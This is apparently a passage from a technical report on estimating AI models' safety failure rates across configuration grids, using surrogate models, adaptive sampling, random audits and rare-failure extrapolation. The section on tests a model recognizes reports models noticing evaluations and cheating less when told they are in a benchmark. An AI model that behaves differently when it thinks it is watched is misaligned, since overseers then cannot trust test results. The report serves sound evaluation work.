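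Adapting helps when the results change what the evaluator should do next. Rules for finding cells above a limit are the clearest case, because they use the estimates as well as the variances. If the run in cell 11 had given a logit of −3 instead of −0.5, the total variance would still be 1.19, and Cohn's criterion would still pick an untested cell. But the 95% intervals for all four cells would lie below the 20% limit, though only just for cells 01 and 10, so an evaluator using the straddle rule could stop.

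Another reason to choose runs adaptively is that the noise in an estimated failure rate depends on the rate itself. Reaching a noise variance of 0.1 on the logit scale takes about 40 trials at a failure rate of 50%, 111 at 10% and 1,010 at 1%. Testers therefore need a rough idea of a configuration's failure rate before they can know how many trials it needs.

Binois and colleagues compared five methods on 1,000 simulated problems, each with one input and a budget of 200 runs. The most accurate method chose runs sequentially, using a surrogate that learned how the noise varied. Sequential design with a surrogate that assumed constant noise was not significantly more accurate than an evenly spaced grid.

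The kernel's parameters also change with each refit. If results in early runs vary much more across languages than across temperatures, later runs should cover more languages.

### Repeating a cell or trying a new one

Binois and colleagues derive a noise level above which repeating a run at an existing location reduces the total variance more than a run at any new location would. In the four-cell example, running an untested cell reduces the variance 7.6 times as much as repeating a tested one, so repeating is the better choice only if a run in a new cell costs more than 7.6 times as much.

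When setup is expensive, repeating a configuration can reduce variance more per dollar than running a new one. At 10 cents per trial, 95 trials cost $9.50. If 00 and 11 are still set up, repeating is the better use of money when a new configuration has a fixed charge of more than about $63.

Testers can also return to a new cell later, which gives it value that a one-step calculation misses. Binois and colleagues account for this by comparing sequences of future runs that try a new location at different points and otherwise repeat existing ones. The best amount of repetition depended on the noise. For a noisy epidemic simulator, the methods that repeated most gave the best overall predictions. For an inventory simulator with a stronger signal, a method that repeated each location about five times tried far too few locations. An adaptive version averaged 1,086 different locations in 2,000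 runs and eventually did as well as the best fixed setting.

Binois and colleagues give a rule for dividing trials among cells the evaluator has already chosen. Each cell's share is proportional to the square root of the product of its single-trial variance and a measure of its influence on the other estimates. On the logit scale, a cell with a 1% failure rate gets about five times as many trials as an equally influential cell at 50%. If noise and influence are both measured in percentage points, the 1% cell gets about a fifth as many trials as the 50% cell. The evaluator should therefore decide whether accuracy matters more on the logit scale or in percentage points before dividing the trials.

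### Batches and unequal costs

Testers usually run many cells in parallel, but taking the 20 highest-scoring cells can waste runs on near duplicates. Suppose two untested cells differ only in the wording of the system prompt, each has a posterior variance of 0.5, and their correlation is 0.9. Both score highly. Running one lowers the other's variance to 0.16, so running the other as well would add much less.

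For rules based on variance alone, the analyst picks the best cell, updates the variances as if testers had already run it, and repeats until the batch is full. In the four-cell example, this selects 01 and then 10, which together lower the total variance from 1.19 to 0.33. Rules that use the estimates also need a result for each planned run, and the analyst can fill in the surrogate's current prediction until the real result arrives.

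When runs differ in cost, the usual approach is to divide each run's expected benefit by its cost. *Sequential design of multi-fidelity computer experiments* (2020) does this for simulators that can run at several levels of accuracy, including a model of a building fire. *Truncated Variance Reduction* also divides by cost.

Choosing the run with the largest variance reduction per dollar can keep testers on the current model for too long. Suppose another run on the current model costs $10 and lowers the total variance by 0.1. Loading a different model costs $100, after which the first $10 run lowers the variance by 0.5 and each of ten more by 0.3. The next run would lower the variance by 0.010 per dollar on the current model and 0.0045 on the new one, including the loading cost, so the rule stays with the current model. Yet all 11 runs on the new model would lower the variance by 3.5 for $210,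 or 0.017 per dollar.

*A Finite-Horizon Approach to Active Level Set Estimation* (2023) makes the same criticism of *Truncated Variance Reduction*. Its method plans several measurements ahead, and it reports large reductions in error and sampling effort in tests where effort includes sampling time and travel between measurements. A simpler solution on a configuration grid is to treat all the runs planned for one model at one precision as a single purchase and compare purchases by total benefit per dollar.

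### When to stop

Testers who want to stop before the money runs out need a tolerance for the remaining uncertainty, and it should match the target:

- For a table of failure rates, stop when the widest interval or the average variance is small enough.
- For a weighted average, stop when its own interval is narrow enough.
- For a limit, stop when the expected number of misclassified cells is acceptable.
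- For the worst cell, stop when no other cell has more than a small probability of exceeding the current highest estimate by an amount that matters.

If sampling stops once no cell has a positive straddle score, each cell can still have up to a 2.5% chance of being on the wrong side of the limit. If every cell in the grid had only just passed the test, the expected number of misclassified cells would be about 180 of the 7,200. For a stricter rule, the analyst can replace 1.96 with a larger number or base the stopping rule on the expected number of misclassified cells.

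An evaluator can also stop when the next run is worth less than it costs. This requires assigning a monetary value to the consequences of errors, such as the harm from releasing an unsafe configuration or the revenue lost by blocking a safe one.

### How a wrong kernel misdirects the runs

Every rule except random selection relies on the kernel, so a wrong kernel affects both the choice of runs and the decision to stop. Suppose an analyst assumes a correlation of 0.9 per differing factor in the four-cell example when the true value is 0.2. After the runs in 00 and 11, the surrogate's total variance is 0.46, so an analyst with a tolerance of 0.5 would stop. The true expected squared error summed over the four cells is 2.51. For each untested cell it is 1.13, which is worse than the 1.00 from using the prior mean without any runs.

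In the scaffold study, results from the other three configurations did not predict the damage from map-reduce. Suppose testers have run one model with those three and estimated a correlation of 0.95 between scaffolds. With the same prior and noise variances as before, the untested map-reduce cell has a posterior variance of 0.10, about the same as a cell run once. If the estimated correlation were 0.6, the variance would be 0.53. With the estimate at 0.95, rules that select uncertain cells would therefore skip map-reduce, and the estimate would remain uncorrected.

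A stationary kernel can also lead to poor choices of runs when only part of the grid is irregular. Sauer and colleagues fitted one to a function that varied rapidly in one region and was flat in another. When they used only the most probable parameters, the surrogate fitted noise as if it were signal in the flat region, and Cohn's criterion directed runs away from where they were needed. Averaging over the parameters spread the runs more evenly, but the stationary kernel still could not concentrate them in the rapidly varying region. To do that, they used a deep Gaussian process, which stretches some parts of the input space and compresses others before applying an ordinary kernel.

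A rule that focuses on reducing uncertainty in the regions that look important may waste its early runs, because an uncertain surrogate can misidentify those regions. *Robust Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference via Sampling-Based Adaptive Active Learning (SALE)* (Li, 2026) studies this problem for expensive statistical models. Its method first spends more runs on locating the important regions and later shifts toward measuring them accurately. The method was not the fastest on every problem, but it avoided several severe failures that occurred with other methods. An evaluator looking for dangerous configurations could similarly search broadly before spending many trials on cells near the limit.

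For the 7,200-cell grid, we would choose about one in five runs at random after the first batch. With a budget of 240 runs and a first batch of 60, that means 36 random runs. They have an 84% chance of including any given combination of model and scaffold, regardless of the kernel.

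## Checking the surrogate before relying on it

If the kernel is wrong, testers may skip the cells that would reveal the error, and the surrogate's intervals will still look narrow. The evaluator therefore needs to compare the surrogate's predictions with results that were not used to fit it. The easiest comparison reuses existing runs, but more reliable ones require testing new cells drawn at random.

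### Leave-one-cell-out errors

The analyst hides each tested cell in turn, as in the twenty-cell scaffold grid. If the kernel's parameters stay fixed, this doesn't require a new fit each time. With $C=K+\sigma^2 I$, the prediction error for cell $i$ and its expected variance are

$$e_i=\frac{\left[C^{-1}(\mathbf y-m\mathbf 1)\right]_i}{\left[C^{-1}\right]_{ii}},\qquad v_i=\frac{1}{\left[C^{-1}\right]_{ii}}$$

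Dividing $e_i$ by $\sqrt{v_i}$ gives a standardized error, which should behave like a draw from a standard normal distribution. Bastos and O'Hagan (2009), in *Diagnostics for Gaussian Process Emulators*, treat a standardized error above 2 or below −2 as a sign that the surrogate conflicts with the data. The table shows this check for the two runs in the four-cell example.

| Assumed correlation per differing factor | Standardized error for 00 | Standardized error for 11 |
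|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | −1.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | −3.0 | 3.2 |

A correlation of 0.9 fails in both cells, although it would pass with a prior variance of 4 instead of 1.

The analyst has to hide all runs in the same cell together, since any run left visible would reveal the result being predicted. The analyst should also re-estimate the kernel's parameters without the hidden cells, which is quicker if cells are hidden in groups rather than one at a time.

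A surrogate passes if few standardized errors exceed 2 and the raw errors are small enough for the decision. Both checks are needed because very wide intervals make every standardized error small, even when the predictions are too inaccurate to use.

### Why chosen cells make a poor test set

Leave-one-cell-out errors cover only the cells that testers ran, and an acquisition rule selects cells because their predictions are uncertain or close to a limit. Suppose 90% of a grid's cells fail 5% of the time and the other 10% fail 25% of the time, so the true average failure rate is 7%. A rule that spends half its runs on the riskier group gives a raw average of 15%. The average prediction error can be skewed in the same way, because the surrogate may be much more or less accurate in the cells the rule selects most often than in the rest of the grid.

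Reweighting can correct this if the selection was partly random. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) draws each test item with a probability that depends on its score, then gives more weight to items that were unlikely to be drawn. In the example, the weights would be 1.8 for the safer group and 0.2 for the riskier one, which brings the average back to 7%. But a rule that always runs the highest-scoring cell gives every other cell a probability of zero, and no weights can correct for cells that could not have been selected.

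Berrada and colleagues also tested estimates based only on a surrogate's predictions. With the simple, fixed surrogates in their experiments, these estimates were usually less accurate than the reweighted results.

Part of the budget should therefore go to an audit, a set of cells drawn at random from the whole grid. The 240-run plan includes 36 random runs, but the surrogate has been fitted to them. The simplest solution is to draw 60 fresh cells after the last fit, bringing the total to 300 runs, and to keep the surrogate unchanged until all the comparisons are complete.

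### Standardized errors and coverage in the audit

For each audit cell, the analyst computes a standardized error and checks whether the result falls inside its 95% interval. Both calculations must include the noise of the new run. If the cell's posterior variance and the run's noise variance are both 0.1, a 95% interval for the true failure rate would contain the observed rate only 83% of the time, even with a perfect surrogate. When failures are few, it is better to compute the probability, under the surrogate, of a count at least as extreme as the observed one.

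With a sound surrogate, about 3 of 60 results should fall outside their 95% intervals. If the misses are independent, seven or more would occur only 3% of the time, so seven is a reasonable threshold for failure. A surrogate whose intervals actually cover 80% of cells would fail this check 97% of the time, but one whose intervals cover 90% would fail only 39% of the time. A pass is therefore strong evidence that the intervals are not badly overconfident, but they could still be slightly overconfident.

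Coverage can also look fine when the predictions are wrong jointly. Bastos and O'Hagan fitted a surrogate to 20 runs of a simple two-input function and tested it on 25 new points. The 95% intervals contained 23 of the 25 results, and the squared standardized errors added up to 24.4, almost exactly the expected 25. The Mahalanobis distance, which takes the correlations between the errors into account, was 70.4 when it should also have been about 25. If $\mathbf e$ is the list of errors and $V$ their predicted covariance matrix, it equals

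$$D=\mathbf e^{\top}V^{-1}\mathbf e$$

Suppose two audit cells are near duplicates, and the surrogate's predicted correlation between their errors is 0.9. Standardized errors of 1.5 and −1.5 are unremarkable individually, but together they give $D=45$, compared with an expected value of 2, because such strongly correlated errors are very unlikely to be this large in opposite directions.

In the two-input example, the surrogate had overestimated the correlation range. When Bastos and O'Hagan refitted it with the test points and five more runs included, the estimated range for one input fell from 0.24 to 0.18 and the estimated variance rose by almost half.

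The pattern of the errors helps to find the cause. The diagnoses below follow Bastos and O'Hagan, with remedies adapted to a configuration grid.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One large error | A local irregularity | Run a few neighbouring cells |
| Large errors with the same sign in one part of the grid | A wrong average there, or non-stationarity | Add a term for that part or fit it separately |
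| Large errors close to tested cells | Correlations set too high | Lower them, or average over more values |
| Large errors with no pattern | Variance set too low | Raise the prior variance or the cell-specific variance |
| Very small errors close to tested cells | Correlations set too low | Raise them, which narrows the intervals |

### Errors by factor level

Next, the analyst groups the audit errors by level. Each of the five languages appears in about 12 of the 60 cells, so its average standardized error should be within about 0.6 of zero. But the 7,200-cell grid has 27 levels, and one or two will exceed an equally strict limit by chance. A limit of about 0.9 for a language allows for this.

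The typical size of the errors matters as well as their average. Map-reduce is the least predictable scaffold in the scaffold grid, but an analyst who looked only at averages would have passed it, because the errors of its five additive predictions average zero even though their typical size is 7 points.

If the surrogate will have to predict results for untested levels, such as a new scaffold, the analyst should also hide all the cells for one level at a time. Errors are usually larger in this test because the surrogate has no results from which to estimate the hidden level's effect.

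### Comparison with simpler models

A surrogate that passes these checks may still be no better than a simpler model. The analyst should fit two alternatives to the same runs and compare all three on the audit cells:

- An additive regression on the logit scale has one average and 21 effects for the levels, with no interactions.
- A model with no pooling treats cells as unrelated. For an untested cell, it can offer only the grid's average and an interval as wide as the spread between cells.

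Squared errors compare the models' predictions, while the log score also compares their intervals. The log score is the logarithm of the probability density that a model gave to the observed result, and it penalizes intervals that are too narrow or too wide. For example, if a normal prediction misses by one logit, the log score is −2.2 for a stated standard deviation of 0.5, −1.4 for 1 and −1.7 for 2.

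If the additive regression does as well as the surrogate, the evaluator should use the regression because it is easier to explain. If the model with no pooling does as well, the tested cells contain no usable information about the untested ones, and the evaluator should publish only the results for tested cells and an average from the audit.

### Correcting the average

The audit can also correct the surrogate's estimate of the grid's average failure rate. Let $\hat p(x)$ be the surrogate's prediction for cell $x$ and $r_i$ the observed rate in audit cell $x_i$, for $n$ audit cells. The corrected average is the mean prediction plus the mean audit error:

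$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{x\in G}\hat p(x)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(r_i-\hat p(x_i)\bigr)$$

Because the audit cells are a random sample, the surrogate's mean error on them equals, on average, its mean error over the whole grid. Adding this error to the surrogate's mean prediction cancels the surrogate's bias, even if the grid is irregular or the kernel is bad. With $n$ audit cells whose errors have standard deviation $s_d$, the variance of the estimate is about $s_d^2/n$, which already includes the noise of the audit runs.

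Suppose the surrogate's mean prediction is 9.0%. In the 60 audit cells, the observed rate averages 10.5% and the prediction averages 8.9%, so the mean error is 1.6 points. The standard deviation is 10 points for the observed rates and 5 points for the errors.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit results alone | 10.5% | 1.3 points | 8.0% to 13.0% |
| Surrogate with audit correction | 10.6% | 0.65 points | 9.3% to 11.9% |

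The surrogate was biased but still halved the standard error, because its predictions captured much of the variation between cells. If the predictions had been useless, the corrected interval would still have been valid, but no narrower than the interval from the audit alone. To estimate an average weighted by expected use, testers can draw the audit cells in proportion to use and weight the predictions the same way when averaging them.

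Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator, and machine-learning researchers call it prediction-powered inference, the subject of *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026).

The correction also works for adaptive sampling if the analyst records the selection probabilities. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, apply it to benchmark questions instead of cells. At each step, they divide the prediction error by the number of questions times the probability of choosing that question, using only predictions made before seeing the answer. They built their prediction model from about 2,200 older language models and tested it on about 2,200 newer ones. Coverage stayed close to 95%, falling short by less than a percentage point at the smallest budgets, and showed no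 trend with release date or accuracy.

To use this method on a configuration grid, testers would have to give every cell some chance of selection in every round. Wu and colleagues' default reserves 5% of the probability for uniform sampling, so an error can count up to 20 times as much as it would in a uniform sample. A few surprising results can then dominate the estimate. The intervals also rely on a large-sample approximation. With 1,200 questions, a standard bound that avoids this approximation would give a margin of 157 percentage points either way.

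A corrected average does not measure how accurate the predictions are for individual cells. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which uses a similar check on scores from judge models, notes that the mean error can be zero even when there are errors in subgroups and at the extremes. It suggests also checking the errors within each tenth of the data, though with 60 audit cells, thirds are more realistic. The correction also does not remove the judge's errors unless people label the audit responses.

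### An isolated dangerous cell

Suppose one cell of the grid fails 40% of the time while its neighbours fail 3%. If testers drew all 300 of their cells at random from the grid's 7,200, they would have about a 4% chance of including that cell.

If the analyst does not run an outlying cell with a high rate, a smooth surrogate will give that cell a low estimate, even if the analyst has run all 21 of its neighbours. With the kernel from the four-cell example, the estimate would be about 2%, with an interval of 0.8% to 3.5%, and the true rate would be nine standard deviations away. Adding a cell-specific term to the kernel widens the interval, but the analyst estimates that term mostly from ordinary cells, so the interval is seldom wide enough to include such an outlier.

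A random audit can limit how many such cells there are, without assuming smoothness. If a share $q$ of cells fail, meaning that their failure rate is above the evaluator's limit, the chance that $n$ random cells include none of them is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}$$

If none of 59 randomly chosen cells fails, we can be 95% confident that at most about 5% of all cells fail, which on this grid could still be 360 cells. One failure among the 59 would raise that upper bound to about 8%. Lowering the bound to 1%, or 72 cells, takes 299 randomly chosen cells with no failures. Ruling out even a single failing cell with 95% confidence would take 6,840 runs, which is 95% of the grid.

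These figures assume that testers classify every audited cell correctly. If each run detects a failing cell only 70% of the time, 59 clean cells give a bound of about 7%, and a 5% bound requires 85 clean cells. Cells just above the limit are the easiest to miss, so audit runs need enough trials to distinguish an unacceptable rate from an acceptable one.

If a single dangerous configuration would be unacceptable, the evaluator has to test every configuration customers can use, or the developer has to offer fewer of them.

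### Failures too rare to count

A failure can also be rare within a cell. If 300 trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1%, and the evaluator can't tell a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a way to estimate such rates when safety training has made a failure rare. The method is to make the failure more common, measure its rate, and extrapolate back to the original rate.

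Let $p_M$ be the probability that the model gives to the next token (a word or part of one) before the safety training, and $p_N$ the probability afterwards. ALE samples from modified probabilities that satisfy

$$\log p_\alpha=\log p_M+\alpha\,(\log p_M-\log p_N)+\text{constant}$$

Setting $\alpha=-1$ gives the safety-trained model and $\alpha=0$ the earlier one, while positive values push further away from the training. An unlabeled scan measures how much the outputs change as $\alpha$ rises, and from this ALE picks a value $\alpha^*$ at which failures should be common but not yet near their maximum. A judge then labels about 1,000 responses at that value. Their token probabilities show how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes with $\alpha$, and if that slope is $s$, the estimate at any other value $\beta$ is

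$$\hat P(\beta)=\hat P(\alpha^*)\,e^{(\beta-\alpha^*)s}$$

In one example, $\alpha^*$ was 4.5, and 124 of 1,024 responses failed. With a slope of 1.5, chosen here for illustration, the safety-trained model's failure rate would be about 3 in 100,000.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 estimates with direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. Of the 12 estimates for complete functions, the two least accurate were about one eighth and five times their counted rates. ALE also computes a second estimate by reweighting the same responses, but this estimate works well only if amplification produces the same kinds of failure as the target model. In one task, amplification produced none of the target model's kinds of failure, and the reweighted estimate was 1.3% of the counted rate, while the extrapolated estimate was 131%.

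ALE requires the full token probabilities of both versions of the model, which outside testers often lack. The evidence covers one 8-billion-parameter model writing short code from fixed prompts, so it is unclear how well ALE would work for agents in scaffolds. Where it does work, the analyst could enter the estimate into the surrogate as a logit with a standard deviation of about 0.7, which roughly matches the share of estimates within a factor of three.

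### When an estimate expires

A new scaffold version makes 1,800 of the 7,200 cells out of date, more than a new model version does. The old results may still help predict the new ones, but the old intervals no longer apply.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* recommends testing the mean error on a small labeled sample for each new system or period, and recalibrating or refusing to report a level if the test fails. On a configuration grid, testers would run a random sample of the affected cells and compare the results with the old predictions. If they run 30 cells and the errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, the margin on the mean error is about 1.8 points either way. A mean error of 0.5 points could then reflect a true shift of up to 2.3 points. If the evaluator can tolerate a shift of only 2 points, this sample is too small to justify keeping the old estimate, even though it shows no significant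 change.

Wu and colleagues' results suggest that testers can correct the old surrogate with a new audit instead of keeping it unchanged or starting again, as long as they limit the claim to the average. Their intervals remained valid for newer models because, although the predictions came from older models, the corrections came from the new model's own answers. Providers can also change a model without renaming it, so testers should repeat a few fixed cells on a schedule.

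### Tests that a model recognizes

All of these checks compare predictions with test results. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, both can be wrong in the same way. On the logit scale,

$$f_{\text{test}}(x)=f_{\text{use}}(x)+b(x)$$

where $b(x)$ is the effect of recognition. The surrogate estimates $f_{\text{test}}$ and the audit measures it too, so no interpolation or random sampling within the test can reveal $b$.

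The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In 96% of attempts at one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

Considering that it might be in a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behavior. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect, but naming the test's objective did. Correct and incorrect objectives shifted the results in opposite directions, so evaluators cannot assume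 that recognizing a test always makes a model look safer.

The effect can also differ between versions of a model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% (1.9 logits), while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53% (0.2 logits). The experiment was small and peralice calls it tentative, but a difference this large would make a surrogate greatly overstate the improvement from one version to the next.

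Evaluators can make such cues a factor in the grid to measure how sensitive each model is to them. To estimate $b$ itself, they need results from real use, as in Hsu and Arnesen's comparison.

### What a report must disclose

Developers don't always publish enough to judge these problems. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, but gave little or no estimate of how much behavior changed or in which direction. A report on a surrogate's estimates should state:

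- how many cells the grid has, how many testers ran, and which published rates are predictions;
- the kernel, the likelihood and the acquisition rule, with any changes made after seeing results;
- how testers drew the audit cells, how many trials each had, and whether any of them influenced the fit;
- the audit's mean error, typical error and coverage, including the levels with the largest errors, and the same measures for the additive and no-pooling models;
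- the average before and after correction, with the standard error;
- the upper bound on the share of failing cells, the limit that defines failure, and the chance that a run misses a failing cell;
- the judge's error rates, and whether people checked the audit labels;
- the exact versions and dates of the tests, and the changes that would make the estimates expire;
- how often each model recognized the tests, and the size and direction of any measured effect, or a statement that nobody measured it.

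## How many runs surrogates have saved in published tests

In published tests, surrogates and sequential selection have reduced the number of evaluations by as much as a factor of 65, though in some tests they saved none. Nearly all of these tests involved predicting results for untested items or prompts, not untested configurations. The study closest to a configuration grid is *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (Anwar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which predicted how well robot controllers would do on tasks they had not been tested on.

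| Study | What the method chooses | Surrogate | Reduction in evaluations for the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ProEval* | Test items | Gaussian process | 8 to 65 times, for one model on four benchmarks |
| Wu and colleagues | Test items | Low-rank model | 4 to 5 times with full records of past models, at most 1.3 times with no records for that benchmark |
| Berrada and colleagues | Items to label | Another language model | Typically about 1.5 times |
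| Kher and colleagues | Prompts to repeat | Separate estimate for each prompt | About 1.8 times or more on three benchmarks, none on a fourth |
| Anwar and colleagues | Robot controllers and tasks | Neural network | No overall figure |

### ProEval

*ProEval*, from Google DeepMind, estimates a model's average score on a benchmark from a small number of its items. The experiments covered 16 models and nine datasets of 700 to 2,000 items. In the most accurate version, the kernel comes from other models' scores on the same items. Let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if past model $i$ fails item $j$ and 0 if it passes. The prior mean for an item is the share $\hat u_j$ of the $N$ past models that failed it, and the covariance between items $j$ and $l$ is

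$$\hat\Sigma_{jl}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_{ij}-\hat u_j)(y_{il}-\hat u_l)$$

Two items have a high covariance if the same models tend to fail both. Each answer from the new model updates the predictions for every item, and the average of these predictions is the estimated failure rate. Bayesian quadrature picks the next item to test.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, this method came within 1 point of the true failure rate with 8 to 65 times fewer samples than competing methods, often after only one or two items. An estimate this accurate after one item comes almost entirely from the other models' results. The measure is also generous because it counts samples only until the estimate first comes within 1 point, which can happen by luck before the estimate drifts away.

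The table shows the effects of the kernel and the selection rule separately. Its values are the published errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged over all nine datasets, with a budget of 1% of the items (7 to 20 per dataset).

| Source of the kernel | Error with random items | Error with items chosen by the GP |
|---|---|---|
| No surrogate, plain average | 6.7 points | Not applicable |
| Raw text embeddings | 9.2 points | 10.6 points |
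| Tuned text embeddings | 5.6 points | 7.3 points |
| Other models' scores | 2.7 points | 1.5 points |

Most of the improvement comes from the other models' scores. Choosing items with the GP helps further when the kernel is good, but makes the estimate worse when the kernel relies on text similarity. Without past scores, the method is often less accurate than random sampling. With raw embeddings and items chosen by the GP, it did worse than random sampling on seven of the nine datasets. On StrategyQA, one of the seven, its error was 12.8 points, compared with 6.2 for random sampling. With tuned embeddings, it did worse on five datasets.

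Past scores can also make estimates less accurate if they come from models that behave differently from the target. In one experiment, a prior built from a poorly matched model gave up to 100 times the error of a well-matched one. To avoid this, *ProEval* groups models that behave similarly on other benchmarks and uses only past scores from the target's group. It gives no estimate if that group has fewer than three models.

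Four of the nine datasets concern safety. In these, the model rates comments, conversations or images, and a failure is a rating that disagrees with human safety labels. These datasets don't measure whether the model itself behaves safely, so they don't show whether refusals and harmful compliance follow equally predictable patterns across models.

The paper also proves a bound on the extra error from learning the kernel from past models. The bound requires at least three more past models than tested items, so with 15 past models and a 1% budget, it doesn't apply to eight of the nine datasets. We calculate that a benchmark of 1,500 items with 15 tested would need about two million past models to bring the bound below 100 percentage points at 95% confidence. The evidence for the method is therefore its measured accuracy.

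The surrogate was more reliable at finding failures than at estimating averages. When it searched existing test items using raw text embeddings, 48% of the StrategyQA items it selected were failures, compared with 17% of items selected at random. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the figures were 30% and 7%. A search for failures needs only a rough ranking of the candidates, so it can succeed even with a kernel that estimates averages poorly.

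On a configuration grid, the equivalent of past scores would be complete results for older models in the same cells. A developer who had run every cell for four models could use those results as a prior for a fifth, but four models is a small sample for estimating how 1,440 cells vary together. A developer testing a grid for the first time has no such results, so the versions that use text embeddings are a closer match to their case.

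### A less favorable test of the same method

Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues (2026), another team that included Google DeepMind researchers, tested ProEval's method against a random average and several alternatives in *BayesAME*. Their own method also uses a GP based on past scores, but gives less weight to the prior. They ran each method 200 times from different random starts. In one setting, they drew the ten target models at random from the same pool as the past models. In the other, the targets were the ten best models, and all the past models were considerably weaker.

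The table gives each method's error as a multiple of the random average's error, averaged over six benchmarks with pass-or-fail scores.

| Method | Targets similar to past models | Targets much stronger than past models |
|---|---|---|
| BayesAME | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| BayesAME with random items | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Ridge regression with random items | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Item-response model | 1.07 | 2.34 |
| ProEval's method | 1.36 | 9.96 |

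This comparison puts ProEval's method at a disadvantage because the error measure gives more weight to larger samples. For the average of a random sample, the weight peaks when testers have run half the benchmark, but ProEval's headline result is for samples of about 1%. The test also left out the rule for when to give no estimate. Still, the comparison shows a real weakness in the method, which averages its predictions even for items whose results it has seen. The estimate can therefore stay wrong even after testers have run the whole benchmark.

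Ridge regression, which predicts the target's score on an item from a weighted sum of past models' scores, was almost as accurate as the GP. This was expected, because a GP with ProEval's score-based kernel is itself a form of linear regression on past scores. Adaptive selection added little here, partly because BayesAME chooses items at random whenever many items have identical past scores.

Cordero Encinar and colleagues also estimated several models' results jointly. This reduced the number of items needed when the models' results were strongly correlated, but did slightly worse than separate estimates when they were not. Sharing information across configurations could also make estimates worse when the configurations' results are not strongly correlated.

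Both teams found that a likelihood designed for pass-or-fail data gave worse estimates than assuming Gaussian noise. ProEval's error on StrategyQA was 16.5 points with such a likelihood. Each of these tests had one answer per item, so they are weak evidence about runs of several hundred trials with few failures, where a binomial likelihood helps most. They are still a reason to compare the two likelihoods before choosing one.

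A large change between model generations can remove most of the benefit of past results. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, concludes that random sampling can remain competitive after such a change.

### Active testing with a language model as surrogate

Berrada and colleagues used a language model as the surrogate, showing it a few labeled examples and using its predictions to choose which other items to label. The main experiments covered four text-classification datasets, with versions of Llama 2 as both surrogates and targets. The squared estimation error was typically 32% lower than with random sampling. Because this error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, random sampling would need about 1.5 times as many labels to match it.

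A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well even for a target with 70 billion. The clearest failure was on a set of movie reviews, where the larger surrogate gave poor results for the larger target. The researchers traced this to wrong labels in the dataset. About two-thirds of the 136 items with the largest apparent target error were mislabeled, and removing all 136 fixed the problem.

A faulty judge could also mislead a search for dangerous configurations. If the judge often mistakes safe answers in one language for unsafe ones, an acquisition rule will keep selecting that language. Testers should read some of the responses from any configuration that receives many runs.

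### Repeating the prompts that are still uncertain

Evaluations also need repeated runs because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. Kher and colleagues addressed this problem by giving each prompt's pass rate its own beta distribution, so a result on one prompt carries no information about another. They estimate how many prompts have a pass rate above a limit, and collect each new answer from the prompt where it should most reduce the variance of that number.

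This method took 43 to 44% fewer answers than cycling through the prompts in order on two agent benchmarks, and over 50% fewer on MT-Bench, which compares two models' replies. Repeating prompts also corrected misleading results from single runs. On GAIA, a web-research benchmark, an agent answered 17 of 27 questions correctly in one run, but probably only about six had a pass rate above 90%.

The method saved no runs on the safety benchmark at the strictest limit. The task was to estimate how many of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful prompts GPT-4o mini refuses more than 95% of the time. The model refused most of them almost every time, so the adaptive method used its answers to confirm the same prompts as the simple cycle did. With a uniform prior, it takes 58 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that a prompt's refusal rate exceeds 95%.

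With a limit of 80%, 13 refusals in a row are enough, which leaves more of the budget for uncertain prompts. At limits of 80% or lower, the adaptive method saved 54 to 84%. Adaptive selection should save little, however, on a configuration grid where most failure rates lie very close to the limit, because nearly every cell needs a long run.

A model that is safe on average can also respond unsafely to a particular prompt. There is a 90% probability that GPT-4o mini refused at least one of the harmful prompts less than 2% of the time.

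### Robot controllers and tasks

Anwar and colleagues replayed four sets of existing results as if they were choosing each experiment for the first time.

| Data | Controllers | Tasks | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMSTER, real robots | 5 | 81 | 405 |
| OpenVLA, real robots | 4 | 29 | 116 |
| MetaWorld, simulated | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| MetaWorld, stages of training | 11 | 50 | 550 |

The surrogate is a neural network that takes a description of the controller and the task and predicts the distribution of outcomes. To measure uncertainty, the researchers switch off random parts of the network and compare the resulting predictions. They first run every controller three times on one random task. After that, they make one choice in ten at random. For the rest, they use an acquisition rule that favors informative combinations of controller and task and penalizes changing tasks, which requires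 people to rearrange objects or switch robots.

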